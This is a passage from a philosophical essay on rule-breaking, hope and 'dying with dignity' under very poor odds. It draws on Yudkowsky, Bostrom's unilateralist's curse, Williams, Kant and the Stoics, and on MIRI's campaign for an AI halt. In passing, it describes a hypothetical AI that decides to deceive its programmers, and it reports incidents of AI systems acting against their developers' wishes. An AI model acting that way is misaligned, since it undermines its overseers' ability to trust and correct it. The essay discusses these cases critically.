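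(−0.05 + 0.001) / 2 = −0.0245 percentage points

We should therefore expect a scheme that seems to gain 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points, to do harm. It would have to look 50 times better before it was worth trying. Higher stakes don't change this, because a larger V also multiplies the loss. The expected loss would be about two and a half lives in the town, and nearly two million if everyone alive were at stake.

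The reply depends on the assumption that these schemes do harm on average. If their average effect were zero, the best guess would be a gain of half the estimate, and a large enough V would justify the act however imprecise the estimate was. So besides pointing out that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities, defenders of the rule need a reason to think the errors favour breaking it.

Yudkowsky asked the commenter how likely the proposed acts were to succeed, and whether the world would survive even if they gave it a few more years. The commenter admitted to being poorly calibrated on probabilities below 1 percent and agreed that the odds were low. Someone who is poorly calibrated in that range has little basis for claiming a gain of 0.001 percent. Yudkowsky answered that the plan was apparently to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway, while damaging the reputation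 of people who were gathering resources and watching for real hope.

A reader also argued that if people could cooperate well enough to destroy the world's computers, as some have proposed, they could probably agree not to build dangerous AI, and that agreement would do much less harm. When a drastic plan needs wide support to work, the same support could often achieve the aim more gently.

Another commenter suspected that people talk about hidden side effects because breaking a popular rule makes them uncomfortable, and that they stop looking for effects once they have the answer they want. This warning is fair and applies equally to people who want to break the rule, but it doesn't show which group makes the larger errors.

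### When exceptions are hard to recognise

Philosophers made a general case for keeping rules long before the debate about AI. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, accepted that breaking a useful rule will sometimes do more good than keeping it, but held that people should never break one because they can never know which cases these are. He argued that they know too little about consequences, and that when they consider breaking a rule, they usually want something they would gain by it.

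Suppose that breaking a certain rule is better in 20 cases out of 1,000, and that people judge each case correctly 90 percent of the time. They recognise 18 of the real exceptions but also mistake 98 ordinary cases for exceptions, so fewer than 16 percent of the cases that look like exceptions are real ones. People should still break the rule in those cases if a real exception does more than about 5.4 times as much good as a mistake does harm, so a count of cases isn't enough to justify Moore's "never". But for acts that can lower the chance of survival as well as raise it, a mistake may do as much harm as a real exception does good.

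He added that others will copy a justified breach in cases that don't justify it, and that people who approve a generally wrong act once will more easily approve it again. He limited the advice to rules that are both useful and generally followed.

Yudkowsky had defended a similar view in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He recommended rules that people keep even when breaking them seems right, because they are more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. He was especially firm against self-deception, since people who no longer know the truth can't estimate how much their false belief will harm them.

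Yudkowsky argued that a calculation redone to allow for bias and unforeseen harm may be as biased as the first. He gave the example of an unfinished AI system that decides it should deceive its programmers. Its designers would want that decision to trigger an automatic shutdown, without the system first working out whether shutting down was a good idea. He also observed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for weaker rules, although a more complicated world might call for stricter ones.

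Yudkowsky did not claim that such rules apply in every situation. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and 18 people died. He wrote that he couldn't say a word against the sabotage, even though Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

Rule consequentialists go further: they choose rules for their good consequences and then use those rules to judge which acts are wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains. Most philosophers who judge each act by its own results still recommend following rules when deciding what to do. Besides the risk of miscalculation, they point out that gathering the information can take more effort than the decision is worth, and that people may stop trusting one another if everyone will lie whenever lying seems likely to have better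 results. Philosophers dispute the point about trust more than the others.

Rule consequentialism gives less protection against rule-breaking at very high stakes than one might expect. *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) discusses Brad Hooker's view that the best set of rules includes an overriding rule about preventing disaster. Hooker added this rule because keeping the ordinary rules against lying, stealing and killing could sometimes lead to disaster, and he accepts that it is vague. A burst dam is clearly a disaster, but it is hard to say whether the rule permits the council's lie, because the dam will almost certainly burst either way and raising the dam's chance of holding by 0.02 percentage points may not count as preventing anything.

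### The unilateralist's curse

A better reason to expect errors in favour of acting comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All of them want the common good and none is biased, but each makes a random error in judging the step's value. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, since one person is enough. If v is the true value, F the cumulative distribution of the errors and N the number of people, then

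Chance that somebody acts = 1 − F(−v)ᴺ

Suppose the step does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors, which are normally distributed. One person acting alone would take it 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody takes it is 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

Suppose five engineers in the town can each move the crews to the untested scheme. The scheme is expected to save 15 fewer lives than steady repair, and each engineer's estimate of that difference has a standard deviation of 15 lives. There is then a 58 percent chance that at least one of them starts the scheme, even though all five are honest and fairly competent. This supports the claim that when people see a small gain in breaking a rule, it is often really a loss. Others have probably considered the same act and decided against it. Something similar can happen to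 one person who considers 20 desperate schemes and picks the one that looks best, because they have probably overestimated its value.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because their own decision matters only in that case. If the true values of possible steps also vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, two people should each act only on estimates above 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only on estimates above 1. People who can't do such calculations can share what they know, follow an existing institution or hold a vote. They can still disagree with the group as long as they don't act alone, a policy Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Rule consequentialists could treat such a norm as a real moral principle, and others as a guide to doing good.

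If the five engineers needed a majority, the harmful scheme would go ahead only 3 percent of the time instead of 58. A scheme as beneficial as this one is harmful would still go ahead 97 percent of the time.

The same curse applies when any one person can block a step. If all five engineers had to agree before the repairs could start, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the town would too often do nothing.

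*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done great good, citing Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the habit of conforming already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. They suggest that people remember successes better than failures, and that in the past the curse may have offset too much respect for authority.

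A reader of the reply pointed out that the model assumes everyone wants the common good. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, many of the colleagues who kept silent had taken part in what the papers exposed, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking was wrong. Someone who alone favours an act should ask why the others refused, because a refusal based on fear or self-interest is much weaker evidence about the act's value than one based on an honest estimate of it.

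Tubman could also see whether the people she guided had reached freedom, and change her methods if they hadn't. Someone who lies or steals to raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 gets no such feedback, and may never learn whether the act raised or lowered that chance.

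## Which aim keeps people working and thinking clearly

Work without feedback is also hard to keep doing. A crew repairing the failing dam may work for weeks without learning whether it has improved the town's odds, all while expecting the dam to burst. Yudkowsky offered dignity partly as a way to keep such people working. Thinking about dignity is a good procedure if it leads people to do more useful work and make fewer mistakes.

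### Why people stop

The post *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* summarises the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) People who care about a goal but think they have no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures instead of following the plan most likely to succeed.

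One possible explanation is that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the stakes. Let R be the satisfaction a worker would get if the dam held, and c the effort and discomfort of the work. A worker moved only by these feelings will repair the dam if

(p₁ − p₀) × R > c

Here p₁ − p₀, the rise in the dam's chance of holding, is only 0.001, so R has to be more than 1,000 times c. Hardly anyone can look forward to success that intensely, even though saving ten lives in expectation may be an excellent reason to work. A worker who takes satisfaction in having improved the odds can expect that reward almost every time, so it only has to be larger than c.

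The post lists three remedies. People can change their temperament so that poor odds no longer stop them, change their beliefs until success seems likely, or change their goal. Yudkowsky proposes changing the goal from survival, which humanity either achieves or doesn't, to increasing the log odds of survival, which can rise by any amount.

According to the post, a change of temperament would be ideal but is very hard to achieve, and a new goal distorts people's choices less than a false belief does. Beliefs affect one another, so a crew that has persuaded itself the dam will probably hold may also send away the evacuation bus and ignore the next flood warning. If the crew instead aims to improve the dam's odds of holding, it can still recognize how bad those odds are.

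The dam case can show what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose a discouraged crew turns up half the time. If it adopts a false belief in success, it always turns up but chooses the untested scheme a third of the time. These and the other figures in the table are invented.

| What the crew changes | Chance that it works | Chance that it picks the scheme if it works | Expected lives gained |
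|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 5 |
| Its beliefs | 100% | 33% | 5 |
| Its goal | 80% | 0% | 8 |
| Its temperament | 100% | 0% | 10 |

With these numbers, false hope does no good, because the extra mistakes cancel out the extra work. But if false hope led the crew to the scheme less than about 13 percent of the time, it would save more lives than the new goal. The case for dignity therefore depends on how much each remedy motivates people and how badly it misleads them.

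### Calm and anger

One writer on the same problem thinks people can change their temperament more easily than this suggests. The writer points to computer games in which the enemies grow stronger until the player dies. People enjoy these games and try hard even though nobody can win. The writer describes feeling a similar peace about AI after they stopped wishing the bad news away, while still choosing whatever work seemed likely to help most.

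The writer credits meditation but admits to barely explaining how to do it. Players can also see how long they survived and whether they beat their last attempt, but people working on AI risk have no such score.

A reader of that essay preferred anger. As a parent, the reader was motivated by fury at people who impose the danger on everyone else, and thought anger could unite allies. The reader also conceded that moral outrage tends to make people less accurate and more tribal. Someone who works harder out of anger may then, like the falsely hopeful crew, sometimes work on the wrong thing.

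### A goal within reach

Yudkowsky tells people not to set their hearts on survival, because they probably won't get it, and to want dignity instead, because they can obtain it. Under his scoring, someone who earns humanity one dignity point dies with a hundred of their own.

A commenter on the short post compared this to soldiers facing awful odds who resolve to fight to their last breath rather than convince themselves that a miracle will save them. A reader of the original essay was relieved to stop pretending that the plan would work, and said that being closer to "the ground" made it easier to be creative. People who don't need to believe in success also have less reason to assume they will have the luck it would require.

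However, nobody can observe log odds. The crew will see whether the dam holds, but it can only estimate whether its work raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. This makes it easy for people to believe that they have earned a point when they haven't. The short post likens the new goal to "trying to try", a phrase Yudkowsky had used years earlier as a warning. Someone who only wants to do their best, he argued, can persuade themselves that the first plan they think of is the best one available. (Wanting to look as if one tried is a further temptation.)

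### Readers who refused the aim

Ladish, who recommended looking for outs instead, mainly dislikes the name "dying with dignity." *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* describes a search for the phrase that turned up pages about terminally ill patients who end their own lives. The phrase suggests someone peaceful who has stopped fighting, whereas a card player who is far behind keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

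Ladish also objects to Yudkowsky's advice against hope. Ladish imagines the good future humanity could have, which helps with getting up in the morning but doesn't change Ladish's estimate of the odds. Ladish shares Yudkowsky's concern that people who need to believe in a way out will stop facing the truth, but thinks people can hope without that belief.

In the most upvoted comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader rejected the aim of helping humanity die with dignity, whatever the odds. The reader said it felt like giving up, and expected to fight less hard for it than for a future worth wanting. The reader also didn't want to survive and look back on having adopted that goal, a reason that would apply even to someone whom the goal made more productive. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the forecast as bleak but might motivate people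 more.

One of Yudkowsky's co-workers liked both the essay and the comment, thinking that the essay protects people from losing touch with reality and the comment protects them from losing motivation. The co-worker advised people to try several attitudes and keep the one that worked, and would not have recommended the dignity framing to everyone.

A longer reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is probably doomed. It asks readers to imagine that their mother is starving inside a professionally built vault and that they are unlikely to open the door in time. Its author thinks it is bad advice to tell them to look for dignified plans and not expect to open the door. He or she argues that someone who looks for a way to get her out can still remember how poor the odds are, and is more likely to find even the dignified plans.

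The disagreement is partly about how long people keep searching. Suppose nine in ten ideas for repairing the dam double its odds, while one in ten multiplies them by 20. A crew that is satisfied with its first gain adopts its first idea, which gives the dam a 0.38 percent chance on average. A crew that examines ten ideas has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the better kind. If it adopts the best idea it finds, the dam's chance is about 1.35 percent on average.

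Under Yudkowsky's definition, more points are always better, so there is no reason to stop at the first gain. A crew that took it literally would also examine all ten ideas. But people who choose a goal because they can reach it may be content too soon. A reader of the vault essay pointed out a different mistake, which is that someone determined to win can forget how little of the situation they can see.

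The essay also argues that feelings are separate from beliefs. People can feel strong and eager while thinking they will probably lose, and they can enjoy building skills, friendships and organisations that would help if luck came. The essay argues that going home to spend the remaining years with family would waste that luck, but it also opposes working to exhaustion.

### What happened to the people who read it

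Readers described very different reactions. One wrote that the essay, together with a technical report, had made it clear that nobody knew what to do and finally persuaded them to work on AI alignment. Another had the same experience and decided to reorganise their life. A third cried over the essay and asked for guidance on mental health. Another had no ideas for solving the problem and was only cultivating a garden.

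These accounts seem sincere, but they are poor evidence of how well dignity works as an aim. The essay gave its readers both a terrible forecast and a way to live with it. The reader who took up alignment attributed that decision to learning that experts had no solution, which is part of the forecast. The reader who wept was also struggling with the idea that humanity is doomed. Either might have reacted the same way to an essay that never mentioned dignity.

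People who lost heart and left the discussion were also less likely to comment. Upvotes don't make up for the missing comments, because readers gave such varied reasons for upvoting. Some valued the candour, one trusted Yudkowsky's judgement, and one wanted to give him a hug. A fair test would give two groups the same forecast, suggest a different aim to each, and compare how much useful work they had done a year later.

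### Hope and resolve without good odds

In the short post, hope means believing that success is likely. Philosophers usually mean something less demanding, which fits Ladish's view better. In *The Value of Hope* (1999), Luc Bovens argues that hoping for something means wanting it, thinking it possible but not certain, and spending some mental effort imagining it. By this definition, people can hope for something even when it is unlikely. Bovens argues that hope can be useful, for example by offsetting too much caution, and is also valuable in itself.

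Adrienne Martin's *How We Hope* (2013) asks why two people who want the same outcome and think it equally likely can differ in hope. In Martin's example, two cancer patients who both want to be cured join an early drug trial that has less than a 1 percent chance of helping them. One joins mainly to help future patients, while the other says the chance of a cure keeps her going. Martin argues that a hopeful person treats the chance as good enough to permit certain feelings, thoughts and plans, and treats the attractions of the outcome as reasons for them. The estimate of the chance has to fit the evidence, but building feelings and plans around it is a practical decision, which people can judge by whether it serves their ends.

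A crew could therefore hope that the dam will hold and draw energy from picturing the town safe, while still putting the chance at 0.2 percent and keeping the bus ready. This may be hard in practice, because an outcome people often imagine can start to seem more likely than it is. But they can correct that error about probability without giving up the hope.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, when the evidence suggests that they may well fail. He argues that they can rationally go beyond that evidence and believe they will do it, if it is up to them and they have good enough practical reasons. They are deciding what to do, so they shouldn't treat the matter only as a prediction about themselves.

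Suppose half of all crews in towns like this one quit within a month. On Marušić's view, a crew with good reasons to stay can believe it will stay. It can't use the same argument to believe the dam will hold, because that isn't up to the crew. The council has to predict what the crew will do, so it should still plan for the possibility that the crew quits.

In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that people often give up on long projects because setbacks make them doubt they will succeed, and that the setbacks are real evidence for that doubt. Persevering therefore often requires some resistance to losing confidence. They conclude that this resistance can be rational, though it often isn't, and that whether it is depends partly on the circumstances a person is normally in.

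Early failures may justify only a small loss of confidence. Suppose that a repair method has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and that a sound method works on one attempt in ten. After five failures that chance is still about 13 percent, and after 20 it is about 3 percent. Abandoning the method after five failures may therefore be premature, but a crew that is as confident after 20 failures as it was at the start is ignoring the evidence.

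This defence of grit helps people who begin with some confidence. Yudkowsky already expected to fail, so being slow to change his mind would only have kept him pessimistic. Hope in Martin's sense suits his situation better, since a person can start to hope even when they think success is very unlikely.

People can sincerely try for something they don't expect to get. An engineer who expects a dam to burst can say "I am trying to hold it", though it would be odd for her to say "I will hold it". To try, she has to think success is possible and let that goal guide what she does. If she learns that a dull repair nobody will notice is twice as likely to work as her current one, she should switch to it. An engineer who aims at dignity points should also switch if she counts them honestly, so her effort can be just as sincere.

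### A call for a halt

Yudkowsky made an attempt of this kind in March 2023, with a TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new AI training runs. In an interview recorded the next day, the host remarked that governments probably wouldn't agree and asked what the article was for. Yudkowsky replied that he had also thought agreement very unlikely, but that friends had told him people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea. He still expected everyone to die, but not even trying to say what ought to be done seemed to him foolish and "to lack dignity".

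One of his two reasons was that it is foolish to stay silent if an article takes little effort and might help. The maximising rule supports that reason without any appeal to dignity. What his friends had told him may also have raised his estimate of the article's chances, so this isn't a clear case of someone acting without any hope of success.

The response to Yudkowsky's TIME article surprised his colleagues. According to MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024), it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky had assumed that a halt had no popular support. If he had stayed silent for that reason, he would have learned less about whether he was right. Silence can also help make such a forecast come true, because a halt needs many supporters, and each may keep quiet because they expect the others to refuse. Clearer Thinking,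 a podcast that interviewed MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, raised the question of whether resignation to a bad outcome is itself part of the danger.

In a strategy update for 2024, MIRI explained why it now ranked policy above research. Its leaders had already judged that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. They thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan they knew of even less likely to succeed. This argument compares the plans' chances of success, and it would support the same decision without the idea of dignity points.

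One member of staff disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote that MIRI could contribute more through technical research, which might also persuade regulators and AI companies. A reader worried that widespread hopelessness would discourage people from attempting scientific work at all. The reader wrote that Einstein and Darwin had made sudden progress on problems that looked confusing until somebody solved them, so a bleak outlook was weak evidence that alignment would stay unsolved for years.

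MIRI's campaign grew in 2025. Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky accepted that it might put some people off. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes him as saying that someone has to describe what is happening "and then see how the world responds". The book became a bestseller, and a congressman held it up in Congress the following January, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall in a post for its first anniversary. (So8res is Soares's username.)

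Members of MIRI's staff also worked out what a halt might involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that countries stop dangerous advances in AI while people keep access to current, safe uses. The proposal is more than fifty pages long, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of the kind of agreement many people have called for.

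MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), lists a newspaper article in favour of a halt, six new papers on AI governance, a daily news service, seven translations of the book and some generous donations. Most of this is activity and attention, which do not amount to a halt. The update also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat to human existence.

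A potential donor had earlier asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded. An employee, speaking personally, called the book a clear success and described a research effort from 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", although the research had produced essentially nothing. Without a record of how likely MIRI thought the research was to succeed before it began, a donor can't easily tell whether it was a good bet that failed or a bad bet.

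By the autumn of 2026, MIRI wrote that a global conversation about AI had begun. It mentioned the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, calls by AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted against their developers' wishes. MIRI's campaign may have contributed to this change, but the incidents would have alarmed people anyway. Even MIRI's leaders found it hard to predict what would help. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Coxon contacted Soares, now MIRI's president, shortly before resigning. Soares suggested organising colleagues instead, and later said he was very glad that Coxon had ignored the advice.

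The phrase "death with dignity" may have hurt the campaign. Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), opens by recalling the 2022 essay that announced that strategy. The review therefore first presented MIRI as an organisation that had said it was preparing for defeat, although MIRI had by then been campaigning for a halt for more than two years.

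MIRI's record is good evidence that people can spend years on a plan they expect to fail. It is weaker evidence that aiming for dignity kept them working, because they also thought their chances had improved, and anyone who became discouraged could leave. In October 2026, Soares put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50 percent, but he said that he didn't think this was inevitable and was doing everything he could to prevent it.

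Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, so he seems to live as if his forecast will come true, even as he works to prevent that. He also adapted a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis hoped that if an atomic bomb came, people would be doing ordinary things such as playing tennis. Soares would like them to be lobbying their governments for treaties against nuclear weapons, which might also make the bomb a little less likely to fall.

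## The worth of trying well, apart from success

Many people believe that a good attempt has worth even if it fails. If the town's dam bursts and one member of the repair crew survives, the relatives of the dead may thank her for trying. Whether this worth can help a town choose a plan depends on what the relatives are thanking her for.

### What people praise in a failed attempt

Praise for effort can be praise for a good motive, sacrifice, skill, or faithfulness to a role or principle. An admirable person often shows all four, so separating them requires comparing people who differ in only one.

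Two equally skilled and equally tired welders mend identical gates in the dam, but from different motives. One wants the people in the valley to live, while the other wants to see herself as the kind of person who saves a valley. Bernard Williams's *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976) draws the same contrast between a man who acts out of love for Isolde and one who acts out of concern for his image as "a great Tristan". Most of us think better of the lover, and of the welder who cares about the valley. The gates are equally strong, though, and a council can decide which one to mend but not why the welder mends it.

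If both welders have the same good motive but one works in pain from an injured shoulder, she sacrifices more for the same repair, and the town owes her more thanks. But the pain can't be what makes the repair worth doing, or the town could improve its plan by hiding her painkillers. Sacrifice is better understood as evidence about motive, though the maximising formula counts it against a plan. Williams observes that someone who sacrifices a lot has less room to admire their own virtue, though they may still do so.

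Skill is harder to isolate because it usually changes the chance of success, so the comparison needs a case where it can't. Suppose two doctors treat patients with the same incurable disease. Both care about their patients and work through the night. One gives the right treatment, and the other misreads the chart and gives a useless drug. Both patients die when they would have died anyway. Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, quotes Aristotle's remark that "even those whose recovery is impossible may be properly treated". Only the first doctor did her job, although it made no difference to either patient. At the dam, good welding does raise the chance of success, and the 0.2 percent figure already includes it. Anyone who gives extra credit for skill there needs to explain why this doesn't count the welding twice.

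Faithfulness depends on what a person has promised. Suppose the dam's keeper, who promised to stay until the valley was empty, and a passing volunteer, who promised nothing, both leave the dam at midnight to go home to their families. They are equally tired and equally useful there. Only the keeper has broken her word, even though both did the same thing for the same reason. A principle such as honesty binds people in a similar way, but it applies to everyone, not only to those who have taken on a role.

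### A good will that achieves nothing

The best-known defence of failed attempts comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. He wrote that it would still shine "like a jewel", and he compared its usefulness to a mere setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle and attracts people who are not yet experts.

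Kant added in brackets that by a good will he meant the summoning of every means in a person's control, not "a mere wish". A crew that wants the dam to hold but leaves its best pump unused has only the wish. So does a crew that chooses a more impressive scheme when it knows that steady repair is more likely to save the dam.

Kant thought courage, resolution and perseverance were good in many respects but could become extremely bad in someone whose will is not good. For example, a thief who works all night in freezing water to steal the town's pumps may show as much skill and endure as much hardship as anyone on the crew.

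Kant's condition allows for honest mistakes. If the person who proposed the untested scheme checked their estimate as well as they could, their will may be as good as that of anyone doing the repairs. This does not justify the scheme itself, because Kant is describing the worth of a person's will.

### The Stoic archer

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, went further than Kant. They held that virtue is the only real good and is enough for happiness. In their view, health and wealth make no difference to happiness, but a virtuous person must still take proper care of both. Cicero reports in *De Finibus* that they thought the only good is doing everything one can to obtain such things, even if one never obtains them.

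Critics complained that this gave the Stoics two final goals, virtue and the things virtue pursues. Cicero has a Stoic speaker answer with the case of someone whose task is to shoot an arrow straight at a target. Her ultimate end is to do all she can to shoot straight. Hitting the target is "to be selected but not sought", in the translation Sellars quotes in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*.

Scholars disagree about the comparison, and the Latin text may be corrupt. Many, including Sellars, take the Stoics to mean that virtue resembles archery, medicine or navigation, in which an expert can do everything right and still fail. Klein argues that the comparison came from a critic, Carneades, and that Cicero's speaker is drawing a contrast. Ordinary archers want to hit the target, and the value of archery depends on hitting targets, but Cicero's archer intends only to aim well. A little later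 the speaker says that wisdom is like acting or dancing, where the performance is itself the end, rather than like navigation or medicine.

On either reading, the archer has to aim at the target. If she chose a graceful shot that was less likely to hit, she would not be doing all she could to shoot straight. Klein makes the same point about a Stoic doctor, who does everything in her power to cure the patient because her art requires it, but who does not desire the cure if she is fully rational.

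The Stoic view that a doctor should want only to treat her patient well, and not also want the patient to live, is difficult to accept. It protects her from regret, since she always gets what she wanted, but most patients would like their doctor to want them to live. A crew repairing a dam can take as much care as the Stoics' archer and still want the dam to hold.

### A right to action but not to its fruits

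In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, the warrior Arjuna doesn't want to fight a battle against his own relatives, and the god Krishna tells him why he should. In Mukundananda's translation of verse 2.47, Krishna says that Arjuna has a right to perform his prescribed duties but is not entitled to the fruits of his actions. He adds that Arjuna should never consider himself the cause of the results and should not be attached to inaction.

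People often quote only the part about fruits, which can then sound like permission not to care how things turn out. Tilak and Sukhtankar, in *Bhagvad Gita Rahasya*, explain that the four parts complete one another. In their version, a person never controls whether they obtain the fruit, so the wish for a particular fruit should not be their motive, but they should not insist on doing nothing either. A classical commentary on the website Shlokam links that last warning to the question of why people should do painful work at all if they don't desire its results. The commentator answers that Arjuna should not think this way.

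The verse puts more weight on role than Kant or the Stoics do, because the action it concerns is a prescribed duty. It doesn't explain how to choose between two ways of carrying out that duty. But a keeper can't perform a duty to hold back the water without trying to hold it back, just as Arjuna can't fight a battle without trying to win. Admiration is also a fruit of action, so someone who picks a worse plan because it will look noble is working for a reward, which Krishna tells Arjuna not to do.

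Each of these teachings is about the spirit in which people should pursue a result they may not get. People who follow them still have every reason to find the best way of pursuing that result, so none of the teachings supports choosing one of Plan 1's rivals for the sake of appearances.

### Moral self-indulgence

People who refuse to do something terrible, even when doing it would lead to a better outcome, may seem to care more about their own virtue than about anyone else. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence. In one of his cases, a man can shoot one person, and if he refuses, someone else will shoot that person and several others. The man refuses, perhaps thinking that at least he will not have done the killing, but a critic would say he is protecting his own virtue while more people die.

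A critic could make the same charge against Yudkowsky's praise for careful AI companies that stop while a careless one carries on. If stopping helps nobody, the critic could say that the careful companies have gained only a clean record for themselves.

Williams accepts that self-indulgence is a real fault but thinks people are often wrongly accused of it. The fault lies in the motive. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs and takes pleasure in how things will be once they have it, while a self-indulgent person thinks about their own generosity and takes pleasure in having expressed it. Refusing the act that would have the best results doesn't prove that someone has this self-indulgent motive. A man who dies bravely doing what he takes to be his duty, in a project that does more harm than good, may be foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent.

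People who maximise good results can have this fault too. Williams imagines someone who abandons a person who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare, but seems to care mainly about his image as a virtuous utilitarian. In the town, this might be a planner who takes the evacuation bus away from five people for the greater good and enjoys being hard-headed about it.

The thought "not through me" is not a motive in itself either. Someone who refuses to shoot has some other reason, which might be fear of pollution, which could make the refusal cowardly, or horror at killing a person. Williams says something similar about integrity. People show it when they act from the motives that are most deeply their own, but those motives are about other things. He doubts that anyone can be taught integrity directly, because they have to learn to care about something.

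He gives no easy test for telling the motives apart, and thinks it is hard even in one's own case. But the motives lead to different actions. Suppose a better welder arrives at the dam. The welder who cares about the valley hands over her torch at once, while the one who wants to be a rescuer finds reasons to keep it. When people choose a plan on grounds of conduct, it is fair to ask whether they would be equally glad to see somebody else carry it out.

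Williams also doubts that we can call such a refusal wrong while admiring the person who made it, as Mill's separation of the act from the agent would allow. If it is good that some people can't bring themselves to shoot, it is odd to say they should have deliberated better, because they deliberated as such people do. We would have to accept that it is sometimes good for people to do the wrong thing.

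This is a strong defence of the people, but it gives a council less help. Its members can admire someone who would never lie to the crews and still need to know whether telling the truth will lead to deaths. Williams chooses cases in which the terrible act is certain, beyond reasonable doubt, to prevent something worse. He adds in a note that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result must be to justify it. Success at the dam is very unlikely, so the case against a horrible act is stronger there than in his examples.

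### An aim that is too easy to meet

A person can avoid vanity and still set too low a standard. Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* (2008) compares meaning to flip a switch with meaning to try to flip it. Taken literally, these are different goals, though in ordinary speech they are nearly the same because no plan is certain to work. Someone who means only to try wants a plan that might flip the switch, and reaches that goal as soon as the plan exists, whether or not the switch flips.

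Yudkowsky gives an example of trying that demands little. Someone who wants to try to make a million dollars buys a lottery ticket with the last dollar left after lunch. They have tried, and have even tried their best with the money available, though actually making the million might have required three times their savings. Yudkowsky points out that people can call whatever small resource they choose to use "available", then congratulate themselves on using all of it.

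Kant's condition also has this problem. It requires a good will to use every means in its control, but a tired crew can always decide that the pump across town is out of its control. The archer who does "all she can" can excuse herself in the same way. Someone who values trying well has to judge the attempt by what the result requires, because otherwise whatever effort people were willing to make would count as trying well.

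One commenter replied that superficial trying is often right. They had tried to become a historian and failed, then tried mathematics and became a mathematician. Giving up sleep and every other interest for history would have been foolish, because a half-hearted attempt is enough when something is hard and not very important. Another commenter tries things to learn how they fail, like an engineer who sets up a receiver before launching a rocket that will probably explode. These are good reasons to make a small attempt, but a crew that tests a cheap sealant for an afternoon can honestly say only that it learned something, not that it did everything it could for the town.

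Yudkowsky therefore objects mainly to how people judge themselves. His remedy, "Win, or fail", would leave someone who probably can't win with only failure to aim at, which may be why he later proposed an aim they could reach. A fairer remedy is to let other people judge the attempt. An outside engineer can ask which pumps the crew left in the shed, how many repair methods they compared, and whether they would have stopped work at six o'clock if their own children had been in the valley.

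### Why an attempt should matter if its object does not

Carneades, a sceptic of the second century BC, had the more basic objection that no skill is concerned with itself. Medicine is concerned with health and navigation with steering a ship, so the skill of living must also have some object outside itself. If that object is worth nothing, it is hard to see why pursuing it should be worth anything. If it is worth something, then virtue isn't the only good, and the Stoics should admit that a good life also needs some luck.

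The Stoics held that some skills, such as dancing, are unlike medicine because they don't aim to produce something else. They also compared virtue to ball games, in which how people play matters much more than where the ball ends up. Epictetus, a later Stoic, described Socrates at his trial as playing ball, in good form, with prison, exile and poison. Klein connects this comparison with the modern philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games, in which playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Getting a golf ball into a hole from 220 yards in one stroke may be worth doing even though nobody needs the ball to be there.

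Games show that an activity can have value even if its goal has none, but they are a poor model for a rescue. Golfers accept the rule against carrying the ball to the hole because they want the difficulty, while a crew that refused to use a crane for that reason would be risking other people's lives. The flood also matters much more than the position of a ball, and its importance is the crew's only reason to be at the dam.

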